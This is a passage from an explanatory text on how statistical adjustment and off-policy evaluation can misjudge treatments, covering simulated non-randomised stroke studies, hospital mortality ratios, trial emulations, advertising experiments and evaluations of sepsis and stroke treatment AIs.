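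### Flawed studies built from good trials

Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, used data from two large trials to build thousands of small non-randomised studies. The International Stroke Trial assigned stroke patients at random to take aspirin or avoid it. The European Carotid Surgery Trial tested an operation on a neck artery in patients at risk of a stroke.

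The researchers imitated a study that compares two places by taking treated patients from one region, such as Scotland, and untreated patients from another, such as Spain. They imitated a before-and-after study by taking untreated patients from the first half of one region's recruitment period and treated patients from the second half. They also drew randomised comparisons of the same size from the same data. For the aspirin trial, they did this 1,000 times in each of 14 regions, producing 14,000 studies of each kind with 200 patients per study.

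Before any adjustment, the aspirin studies that compared regions were right on average, because for every comparison of Scotland with Spain there was one of Spain with Scotland, so the errors cancelled out. Individual studies were unreliable, however. Half found a statistically significant effect, compared with 9% of the randomised comparisons, and 21% found that aspirin did significant harm. Comparisons between British cities, which are closer to what a real researcher would do, were almost as unreliable. In the surgery trial, comparing regions added hardly any error.

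An ordinary confidence interval does not account for such differences between places. Deeks and colleagues calculated that an aspirin study of 1,000 patients across regions would need an interval about five times as wide as the usual one. A study of 10,000 patients would need one 16 times as wide, because extra patients reduce only the chance error.

They then tried eight ways of dealing with case mix, using ten features recorded in the aspirin trial, including age, blood pressure, consciousness and a count of neurological deficits such as weakness in a limb. The simplest was to keep only the studies whose two groups showed no significant difference on any feature. Only 1% of the aspirin studies across regions met this condition, and 27% of those still found a significant effect. Another method was stratification, the two-step calculation used above for the 2,000 patients. Three versions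 of logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a bad outcome, made the results more scattered than no adjustment did. Three methods using propensity scores did somewhat better, but between 27% and 34% of the studies still found a significant effect.

In the before-and-after studies of aspirin, adjustment by logistic regression moved the average result closer to the randomised one in six regions and further from it in eight. For Scotland, the randomised odds ratio was 0.78 (a ratio below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with aspirin). The before-and-after studies gave 1.23, and adjustment raised this to 1.40. For the Netherlands, the unadjusted ratio of 0.85 was almost the same as the randomised 0.88, but adjustment raised it to 1.14.

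Deeks and colleagues also filled the aspirin group with patients who had better prospects, to imitate confounding by indication. The table shows the average odds ratios. The randomised comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.91.

| What the selection depended on | Unadjusted | Stratification | Logistic regression (all features) | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological deficits, included in the adjustment | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
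| Consciousness, left out of the adjustment | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| The patient's eventual outcome | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.57 to 0.58 |

Every method worked when selection depended on one factor that the analyst had on record. When the analyst lacked the factor, propensity scores removed a little over half of the bias and logistic regression removed less than a third. The last row represents doctors who judge a patient's prospects from many signs. It is a harsher test than real practice, because no doctor knows the outcome in advance, but of the three it most closely resembles the private judgement that causes confounding by indication.

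### Why adjustment can make things worse

An omitted factor can explain why adjustment corrects too little, but not why it overcorrects or moves the estimate further from the true value. Deeks and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that errors in measuring different features may be correlated. Stress on the day of admission, for example, may distort both a patient's blood pressure reading and another measurement. In their invented example, the true odds ratio is 0.5 and the unadjusted one is 1.28. Adjusting for one badly measured factor lowers the estimate slightly, to 1.17. Adding a second factor, with errors in the same patients, raises it to 1.32, which is worse than no adjustment.

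The other explanation is a quirk of odds ratios that involves no bias. Deeks and colleagues give an invented trial in which a risk factor is equally common in both groups. The odds ratio is 9 both for patients with the factor and for those without it, but 5.4 for all patients together. Logistic regression and stratification estimate the 9, whereas an ordinary trial report gives the 5.4, so the two can differ when neither is wrong. This may account for part of the apparent damage from adjustment, since the quirk pushes adjusted ratios away from 1, as happened in Scotland. It can't account for the Dutch result, which crossed from one side of 1 to the other, even with propensity scores.

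Two trials, both about stroke, can't show how often adjustment does harm. The studies were also small, and the regressions were simple. Vansteelandt, in *An overview of developments on risk adjustment from the causal inference literature*, describes newer "doubly robust" methods, which model both who gets the treatment and how patients fare, and need only one of the models to be right. They reduce the errors from choosing a bad model, but still assume that the records include every relevant factor that differs between the groups. In other ways, the test by Deeks and colleagues favoured adjustment, because a doctor had considered every trial patient suitable for either treatment, and the trial staff had recorded the ten features completely and in a standard way.

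### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also add bias when a recorded factor means different things in the two groups. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, with identical patients and care. In each, 500 patients are frail, of whom 30% die, and 500 are not, of whom 5% die. Each hospital therefore has 175 deaths, and a raw comparison correctly finds no difference. But hospital A records frailty in every frail patient, and hospital B in only half of them.

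| | Recorded as frail | Deaths (rate) | Not recorded as frail | Deaths (rate) | Raw death rate | Adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 25 (5%) | 17.5% | 14.4% |
| Hospital B | 250 | 75 (30%) | 750 | 100 (13.3%) | 17.5% | 19.6% |

In hospital B, the 750 patients without a record of frailty include 250 who are frail, and 75 of those die, which raises the group's death rate to 13.3%. Of the 2,000 patients in the two hospitals, 750 have a record of frailty, so the weights are 37.5% for patients with a record and 62.5% for those without. The adjusted death rate is 0.375 × 30% + 0.625 × 5% = 14.4% for hospital A and 0.375 × 30% + 0.625 × 13.3% = 19.6% for hospital B. Adjustment has created a difference of five percentage points between two equally good hospitals.

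British hospitals have often received such results as standardised mortality ratios, which divide actual deaths by the deaths expected for patients with the same recorded features, and multiply by 100. Across both hospitals, 30% of patients with a record of frailty die, as do 10% of the rest. Hospital A therefore has 150 + 50 = 200 expected deaths, and its ratio is 100 × 175 / 200, or about 88. Hospital B has 75 + 75 = 150 expected deaths, and its ratio is about 117.

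Epidemiologists call this mistake the constant risk fallacy. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes it as ignoring that a risk factor may relate to the risk of death differently in different hospitals. The earlier result, that adjusting for a badly recorded yes-or-no factor gives an estimate between the unadjusted and true values, does not apply here because it requires the same error rates in both groups.

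A factor can cause the same problem even when every hospital records it accurately. If one hospital admits emergency patients whom another would treat and send home, "emergency admission" will indicate a lower risk at the first hospital than at the second.

Mohammed and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, tested whether each factor in the adjustment carried the same risk in every hospital. They used about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the English West Midlands, whose ratios ranged from 88 to 140. In the invented example, a record of frailty multiplies the death rate by 6 in hospital A and by 2.25 in hospital B. Mohammed and colleagues found large differences of this kind for several factors. For two of them, emergency admission and an index of patients' other illnesses, they could point to differences in how the hospitals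 admitted patients and coded their records. They concluded that these two were unsafe to adjust for, and that it was "less than credible" to read the ratios as differences in quality of care.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, from the Imperial College London unit that had developed the ratios, replied in *Monitoring mortality* (2009). They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but said that the size of the effect is what matters, and they called Mohammed and colleagues' numerical illustration extreme and artificial. The same objection applies to the example above, in which one hospital misses half of its frail patients. It is fair, because a factor can carry different risks in different hospitals without changing the ratios much. A difference in risk could also reflect care, if one hospital treats its frail patients worse. Checking the records against a sample of patients in each hospital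 would show how large the distortion is.

### When an AI improves the notes

An AI that helps clinicians keep records could improve a hospital's adjusted results without improving care. This is an inference from the arithmetic in the hospital dispute, and none of these studies tested it. Suppose hospital A uses such an AI and hospital B doesn't. Hospital A's patients are no more ill than hospital B's, but they look sicker on paper because the AI records more of their conditions. Hospital A's expected number of deaths is therefore higher, which makes its adjusted results look better. If the same AI also recommends treatments, an evaluator could conclude that its recommendations save lives when it has only made the notes more complete. The same error could occur when comparing one hospital's results before and after it introduces the AI, or in a workshop where diagnostic software logs more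 faults per machine than the mechanics used to.

One precaution is to adjust only for what staff recorded before the AI became involved in the case. Another is to adjust for measurements rather than labels such as diagnoses. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one diagnosed in the notes with stroke and the other with fainting. Adjusting for diagnosis treats them as different, but their blood test results would be much the same in any hospital. Measurements protect the comparison less if the AI also changes which patients have the tests.

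### Copying drug trials in insurance records

Adjustment has done better where researchers planned the comparison around a particular trial. In a trial emulation, they apply the trial's protocol (who is eligible, which treatments to compare, which outcome to count, and when to start counting) to existing records as closely as the records allow. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which did this for 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. The team matched patients on propensity scores to balance more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol publicly before comparing outcomes.

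Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE, in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. The table compares the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the emulations' results rose and fell exactly in line with the trials'.

| | Pairs | Correlation | Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | Difference small enough to be chance |
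|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closer emulations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, looser emulations | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| 2026 review, closer emulations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

Wang and Schneeweiss classed an emulation as "close" based on factors such as whether the records captured the outcome well and whether patients started the drug outside hospital, where insurers see the prescription. They separated closer from looser emulations only after they had met difficulties with such factors, which could have made agreement in the closer group look better than it was. The 2026 review applied most of their criteria to a much wider set of studies. Agreement was again better among the closer emulations, though not as good as in RCT-DUPLICATE.

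Wang and Schneeweiss also published the estimates before matching, so readers can see what adjustment contributed. Of the 30 emulations with a single overall result, adjustment brought 21 closer to the trial's result, moved eight further away and left one where it was. Some of the eight may be due to chance, because the trials' own results are uncertain. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in the two groups, was 0.87. The raw insurance data gave 0.57, which would have meant a much larger benefit, and adjustment brought it to 0.82. Adjustment performed much better in these emulations than in the stroke data, and the emulations were far larger and had ten times as many recorded characteristics.

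Adjustment was not good enough in every case. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, found a clear benefit, with a ratio of 0.85. The emulation of that trial from insurance data gave a ratio of 1.13 after adjustment, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.23, so anyone with only that data would have concluded that the treatment did harm.

These trials were also favourable cases. The team dropped any candidate trial for which the databases lacked the main confounders or had too few patients, or for which matching failed to balance the groups. In nearly every case, the trial's result was already public when the team chose its methods. The team finished two emulations before the trial results were available. It estimated 0.91 for CAROLINA, where the trial later found 0.98, and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, where the trial found 1.28. The PRONOUNCE result is weak support because the trial's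 confidence interval, 0.59 to 2.79, was wide enough to include very different estimates.

Wang and colleagues cite an older analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons between a study of routine records and a later trial. The studies of routine records markedly overestimated the treatments' effects. Most research of that period did not follow a trial's protocol, so poor design may have contributed to the overestimates as much as hidden confounding did.

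The average across many studies is a poor guide to any one of them. In the 2026 review, the emulations' estimates were on average only 3% lower than the trials', but only half of the pairs agreed fully on statistical significance. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 earlier reviews, also found little difference on average but classed 43% of the individual differences as extreme. Deeks and colleagues found the same pattern in their comparisons between regions.

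### When an algorithm made the choice

In drug research, doctors and patients choose the treatment, but on Facebook an algorithm chooses who sees an advertisement, which is closer to an AI whose decisions take effect automatically. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments in which Facebook had randomly withheld an advertiser's campaign from some users, which revealed the campaign's true effect. They then set the control groups aside and tried to recover that effect by comparing the remaining users who had seen the advertisement with those who had not.

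The researchers had more than 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. They used matching on propensity scores within strata and the newer method of double machine learning, which predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will respond. The table gives the median increase that each approach attributed to the advertising.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
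|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method overstated the typical effect almost fivefold. An earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million users also did not reliably recover the true effects, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019).

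Gordon and colleagues blame the data, not the statistical methods. Each time Facebook can show a user an ad, it runs an auction among advertisers, and the outcome depends on the bids and on what the system predicts about that user at that moment. Platforms don't usually keep those details for later analysis because there are too many. The 5,000 features therefore described the users in great detail but left out much of what determined which ads they saw.

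An AI developer could avoid this failure by saving the exact input the system received for each recommendation. That record would be enough if the recommendations always took effect, but where a doctor or mechanic can refuse them, it would still lack that person's reasons.

### What an evaluator can know in advance

An adjusted comparison is commonly said to be trustworthy if it has three features, one of which is that the alternatives are similar, such as two drugs that doctors prescribe to the same sort of patient. The NHS's summary of *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, which covers the first ten RCT-DUPLICATE emulations, reports that choosing such drugs makes the results more valid. The reasoning is sound, since sicker patients are then less likely to be concentrated in one group. But the 2026 review found no detectable link between agreement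 with the trial and either a well-matched comparison drug or the trial's use of a placebo. An evaluator can judge similarity beforehand by asking doctors how they choose. With AI advice, the alternatives will often be dissimilar, because doctors who don't follow it may do many different things.

A clear start of follow-up is easier to establish. If patients count as treated from admission but get the drug on day three, anyone who dies on day two ends up in the untreated group, and the drug looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study of when to start dialysis that reproduced a trial's finding of almost no difference in deaths. When the researchers analysed the same data in conventional ways that mishandled timing, they got a misleading association. Such errors are easier to avoid when judging AI recommendations, because the time of the advice is usually recorded and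 is the same whether or not anyone followed it.

Adjustment is hardest to judge when the records are rich. In the 2026 review, emulations tended to agree better with trials when they used disease registries or several linked databases than when they used insurance claims alone. But adjustment using Facebook's records, which were richer than any hospital's, failed to match the randomised results. The records need to include the reasons for the choice, and an evaluator can't establish that they do by counting features or, as the aspirin studies showed, by checking that the groups look alike.

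Even when researchers know a trial's result, they can explain little of the disagreement between adjusted and randomised results. Wang and colleagues combined the features that best predicted this disagreement, including a drug that takes time to work, treatment that starts in hospital and a different proportion of men and women. The combined features accounted for about 10% of the variation in disagreement.

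A more direct check is to test the method on a question whose answer is known. Wang and colleagues recommend first reproducing a good trial in the available records, then using the same design for patients the trial left out. A hospital that wanted to evaluate an AI's advice on blood thinners could first see whether its records reproduce the result of a published trial comparing two of these drugs. If they don't, the hospital has good reason to distrust the evaluation. A match is encouraging but not conclusive, because doctors may reject an AI's advice for different reasons than they had for choosing between the two drugs.

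## Scoring an AI's proposed treatments on old records

The drug-trial emulations compared treatments that doctors were already prescribing. An AI that manages a patient in intensive care may choose a new treatment every few hours, and each choice depends on how the patient responded to the last one. Before a hospital tries such an AI, its developers have only the records of patients whom doctors treated without it. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how patients would have fared, on average, if every decision had followed the AI's policy.

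Most medical AIs of this kind have been tested only on old records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records. Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions that maximises a numerical reward, such as +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. Forty-five of the studies tested the AI only on old records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with patients.

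### Counting the patients whose treatment matched

Importance sampling relies on patients who happened to get what the AI would have chosen. At each decision, the evaluator takes the probability that the AI would have chosen the treatment the patient actually got, and divides it by the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that condition. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over all T of her decisions:

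w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)].

Here π is the AI's policy and μ is the doctors' habitual policy, which the evaluator usually has to estimate from the records. The state s is the patient's recorded condition at a decision, and a is the treatment she got. Weighted importance sampling then estimates the value of the AI's policy as a weighted average of the patients' rewards R:

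V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over all patients i.

The unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is right on average if the probabilities are correct, but a single estimate can be far outside the range of possible outcomes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried unweighted methods on 19,275 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. Estimates from the formula above always stay within that range because it averages outcomes that occurred, but they are biased when few patients count.

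Often very few patients received the treatments the AI would have chosen. If the AI always names a single treatment at each decision, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. The table starts with 10,000 hypothetical patients whose doctors have the same chance of choosing the AI's treatment at every decision.

| Chance of agreement at each decision | Patients left after 1 decision | After 5 decisions | After 10 decisions |
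|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 1,681 | 282 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 |

In this example the remaining patients all have the same weight. When weights differ, even a count of the remaining patients is too generous, so evaluators calculate the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.5, because the first patient has 80% of the total weight.

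### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole histories to match. It works backwards from the end of the record:

1. For the last decision, fit a model that predicts the reward from the patient's condition and the treatment she got.
2. Go back one decision. Replace each patient's actual result with what the model predicts she would have achieved if the AI had chosen her next treatment. Fit a model that predicts this new result from her condition and treatment at the earlier decision.
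3. Repeat until the first decision.
4. Enter the AI's first choice for every patient into the last model fitted, and average the predictions.

In symbols, the model learns to predict r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) at each decision, where r is any reward the patient earns at that point, s′ is her next state, π(s′) is the AI's choice in that state, and Q is the model's prediction. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Programmers often fit one model to all the decisions and repeat the update many times.

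Suppose a patient got fluids at 8 a.m., as the AI would have advised, but got nothing at noon, when the AI would have given her a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). She died. Importance sampling gives her a weight of zero. Fitted Q-evaluation still uses her morning data. If its model predicts that 80% of patients in her noon condition survive with a vasopressor, it enters 80% survival as the result of the morning fluids.

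The method can therefore use every record, but the 80% may be a guess. If doctors almost never gave a vasopressor to patients in that condition, the model extrapolates from different patients, and the final figure doesn't show this. The method also relies on the same assumption as importance sampling, that the recorded state includes every confounder at every decision.

Doubly robust methods here use importance weights to correct a model's predictions. Their estimates vary less than those from importance sampling alone, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that they still depend on the effective sample size.

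### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of these methods is the AI Clinician, which was trained to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree widely about both. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe the software in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III. The software divided each record into four-hour steps, sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states, and chose among 25 combinations of doses.

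Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI's policy and kept the one with the best cautious estimate from weighted importance sampling. They then scored it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, and the abstract called the value of its choices "on average reliably higher". Deaths were also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's, but confounding by indication can easily distort this comparison.

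The AI's score of 84.5 is hard to believe because, taken at face value, it means that better doses of fluid and vasopressors would have saved almost every patient. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, so the average reward was 83.6 − 16.4 = 67. The doctors' score of 56.9 is about 15% lower than that, presumably because of discounting. With the same reduction, a policy that saved everyone would score about 85.

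Few patients can have counted fully towards the AI's score. The doctors' fluid doses were close to the AI's about 36% of the time. If agreement at one decision were unrelated to agreement at the next, only about three of the 79,073 patients would match on fluids ten times in a row. The real number would be higher because some patients' doctors would agree with the AI repeatedly, but those patients may well be unusual.

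Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in one of the original graphs, a policy of giving nobody any fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. The researchers blamed the evaluation method. When patients die despite good care, their deaths count against the doctors but hardly count against an AI that would have treated them differently, because importance sampling gives those patients almost no weight in the AI's score.

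Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained the zero-drug result similarly in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The estimate for that policy discards every patient who got a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. The weights can't correct for this if doctors treated every very sick patient, because the policy and the doctors' decisions then don't overlap for those patients.

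They denied that the AI's own score had the same fault, because a bias towards healthy untreated patients would have led the AI to recommend no drugs, and it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good argument against that bias, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's more active policy could be unusual in some other way. The researchers also pointed out that in about two-thirds of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's recommended action more than 5% of the time. That is little protection over a series of decisions, because with a 5% chance each time, only one patient in 160,000 would match four times in a row.

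Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the software using data from 5,366 patients. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the software advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that the example came from a different model and involved only one patient, and added that their own system was far from ready for clinical use.

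Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who worked on the AI Clinician, also worked on the study by Gottesman and colleagues, which concluded that all the importance-sampling methods it discussed were unreliable for sepsis. One doubly robust method put the AI ahead of the doctors, but the lead disappeared with a method that did not use a model of the outcomes. The AI's advice was also unstable. When the researchers sorted the same patients into states again from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated those patients aggressively and many died anyway, so the records contained almost no failures of minimal treatment, and the software favoured it.

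### Dividing records into blocks of time

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on a vasopressor within a single step. The four-hour average may then look normal, as if the doctor had treated a patient who didn't need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

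Frost and colleagues measured how often dividing records into blocks of time reverses cause and effect, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for cases where a nurse or doctor had changed the insulin dose in response to a high or low glucose reading. Staff usually responded to a high reading within about 15 minutes. Suppose a reading at 10:05 is high and someone raises the insulin at 10:20. In a dataset with blocks from 4 to 8 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to noon, the recommended practice pairs the 10:20 decision with the average glucose of the earlier block. The high reading then falls in the block after the one that supposedly prompted the decision, so the extra insulin appears to have raised the patient's glucose. This reversal occurred in more than 70% of the cases, and more often with longer blocks.

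To test whether this affects evaluations, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of some animal studies. Software standing in for a competent doctor treated virtual patients at irregular intervals. The researchers then used three learning methods to train AIs on the resulting records. The AIs that learned from four-hour blocks did worse than the software doctor, and up to 60% worse than AIs that learned from the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original timings, but on blocked data it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the AIs achieved.

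The software doctor acted only on readings that the full dataset contained, so ordinary hidden confounding can't explain the error. Grouping the readings hid some of what had prompted each decision, so a confounder that had been recorded was in effect missing from the analysis. The size of the error may differ in hospitals, because real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them, whereas the simulator chose the intervals at random. But grouping or resampling is common, and 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had done it.

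More patients would not necessarily help if each record merges different patient histories. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) studied this problem for a single decision in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They proved that the merged records identify a policy's value, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, only if all the histories merged into a record have the same importance weight for each action. This weight is the AI's probability of choosing the action divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. For example, a stable patient and one who nearly died could have the same normal average in the records. If the AI or the doctors would treat them differently, their weights will usually differ.

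Shorter blocks preserve more of the timing, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) found that steps of one or two hours did best overall. But shorter blocks also mean more decisions, since three days contain 18 four-hour steps or 72 one-hour steps. With 90% agreement at each step, 15% of patients would match the AI throughout with four-hour steps, but only 0.05% with one-hour steps. Hourly agreement would probably be higher than 90%, since doctors often leave a dose alone, but the loss of matching patients would still be large. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times of decisions and using methods that allow for irregular gaps.

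### A language model that chooses doses

Newer AI has not solved the problem of small effective samples. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated a language model on the same kind of decision as the AI Clinician. Pei and colleagues trained the model to imitate doctors' doses and had it propose eight candidates at each four-hour step. A separate program, trained on patients' outcomes, then picked the most promising candidate. Importance sampling requires the exact probability of each answer, which is hard to calculate when a language model answers in free text, as it normally does. Pei and colleagues therefore restricted the output to 25 dose combinations, whose probabilities they could calculate exactly.

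Pei and colleagues scored the AI and the doctors on 500 patients kept out of the training data, counting survival as +1 and death as −1. The doubly robust value was 0.881 for the AI and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Ignoring discounting, these scores correspond to death rates of about 6% and 17%, but Pei and colleagues warn against reading them as changes in mortality.

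The effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500. By the end of treatment, one patient had two-thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped each step's ratio at 20. Almost half of the ratios reached a limit. The confidence interval looks narrow partly because the calculation kept the fitted models fixed. Other estimates from the same method were impossible. Random dosing, for example, scored −1.498, although the lowest possible score is −1. Even a simple program that only imitated the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small departures from the doctors' estimated habits multiplied over the stay.

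Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the AI, by 0.685 to 0.567. The doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted predictions, so it isn't independent support, although Pei and colleagues take agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone. Fitted Q-evaluation's prediction for the doctors can be checked, because their patients' outcomes are known. When the doubly robust method evaluates the doctors' own policy, every weight equals one and the estimate stays close to the actual outcomes. Fitted Q-evaluation's estimate was 0.100 lower, an error nearly as large as the 0.118 advantage it gave the AI. The comparison would hold only if the error were similar for both policies.

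In another test, on 571 patients in a Beijing hospital, the researchers blended each policy with the doctors' own until the weights were less extreme. The AI's advantage fell to +0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, blended the same way, scored 0.330, the same as the doctors. Since the test couldn't distinguish random doses from the doctors' doses, it provides little evidence about whether the AI's doses are better.

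### An apparent gain in Korean stroke patients

Effective samples can be small even when the AI makes few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) reported on AI policies that made just two decisions for each stroke patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The options were six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients in a Korean registry, but the effective sample size for the standard reward was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients. The AI recommended one drug option far more often than doctors, who had given it to only 2.5% of patients, so the few patients who got it had very large weights.

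Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The study tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward designs, though not every combination. When all five families used the same reward, none showed a clear gain over the doctors. The main rewards used the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, so a gain of 0.167 means a score one point lower on the scale. The standard reward also subtracted 0.3 for death and added 0.1 for a very good recovery.

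With that reward, the AI appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which would stay significant after correction for 14 attempts. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from baseline features, and rewarded the AI only for outcomes better than predicted. Adjusting the deterioration penalty in the same way reduced the gain to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

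| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Disability minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability minus prediction, with unadjusted deterioration penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and deterioration, both minus prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
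| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Disability at one year minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Rhee calls the cause "reward-embedded confounding" and compares it to confounding by indication. Rhee argues that because the reward reflects how sick patients were at the start, the link between severity and outcome falsely appears in the evaluation as a benefit of the AI's policy.

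### Why removing prognosis should change nothing

This explanation fails if the two policies are fixed. Suppose a patient's predicted disability is 4 points, and she would end up at 3.5 under the AI and 3.7 under her doctors, so the AI is better by 0.2. Subtracting the prediction gives −0.5 and −0.3, which still differ by 0.2. The same holds for the average over all patients, because both policies are averaged over the same people.

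Lee and colleagues write the difference between two policies as a sum over actions, in which each action's outcome is multiplied by the difference between the policies' probabilities of choosing it. Those probability differences add up to zero, so any amount that depends only on the patient's baseline, and is therefore the same for every action, drops out. The fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 must have come from something else, and Rhee's methods leave several possible causes.

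One explanation is that the AI's state lacked important features. It included only 421, while the prediction model used 743. If doctors responded to something outside the 421 that also affected recovery, the unadjusted estimate was confounded, and subtracting a prediction that used the missing features would have removed some of the bias. But this is ordinary confounding by indication, in which the AI looks good by favouring drugs that doctors gave to healthier patients, so the explanation doesn't require a special kind of confounding in the reward.

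Some of the extra features may not be baseline features. Rhee describes the larger set as available at admission, but the items removed to form the state include disability at discharge and length of stay. If the prediction model kept them, subtracting its predictions would also have removed any benefit that early treatment had produced by discharge. Rhee estimated that the adjustment absorbs at most 27% of a real effect, but the simulated check added effects directly to the final outcome, so it would not have detected this loss.

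The adjusted rewards also left out the separate terms for death and very good recovery. That omission can't fully explain why the gain disappeared, since Rhee defines both one-year rewards without those terms and the gain disappeared there too. Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward. The effective sample size was 0.21% for the standard policy and 2.5% for one trained on the adjusted reward, so the second policy was probably closer to what doctors already did. The figures in the table therefore differ in which AI is compared with the doctors, as well as in which reward is used.

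Finally, the models may have estimated prognosis badly, and a simpler analysis in the same study supports this. Rhee fitted one model to patients who went home with a statin and another to those who did not, and averaged the difference between their predictions. Subtracting predicted disability from the outcome first reduced the apparent benefit of statins from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Both models already used 719 of the 743 features, so the subtraction should have made almost no difference. It probably mattered because only 4,403 patients went without a statin, too few for their model to capture prognosis accurately. Removing the predictable part of the outcome first leaves less room for such errors. The neural networks in fitted Q-evaluation may have had the same difficulty.

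### An E-value that measures precision

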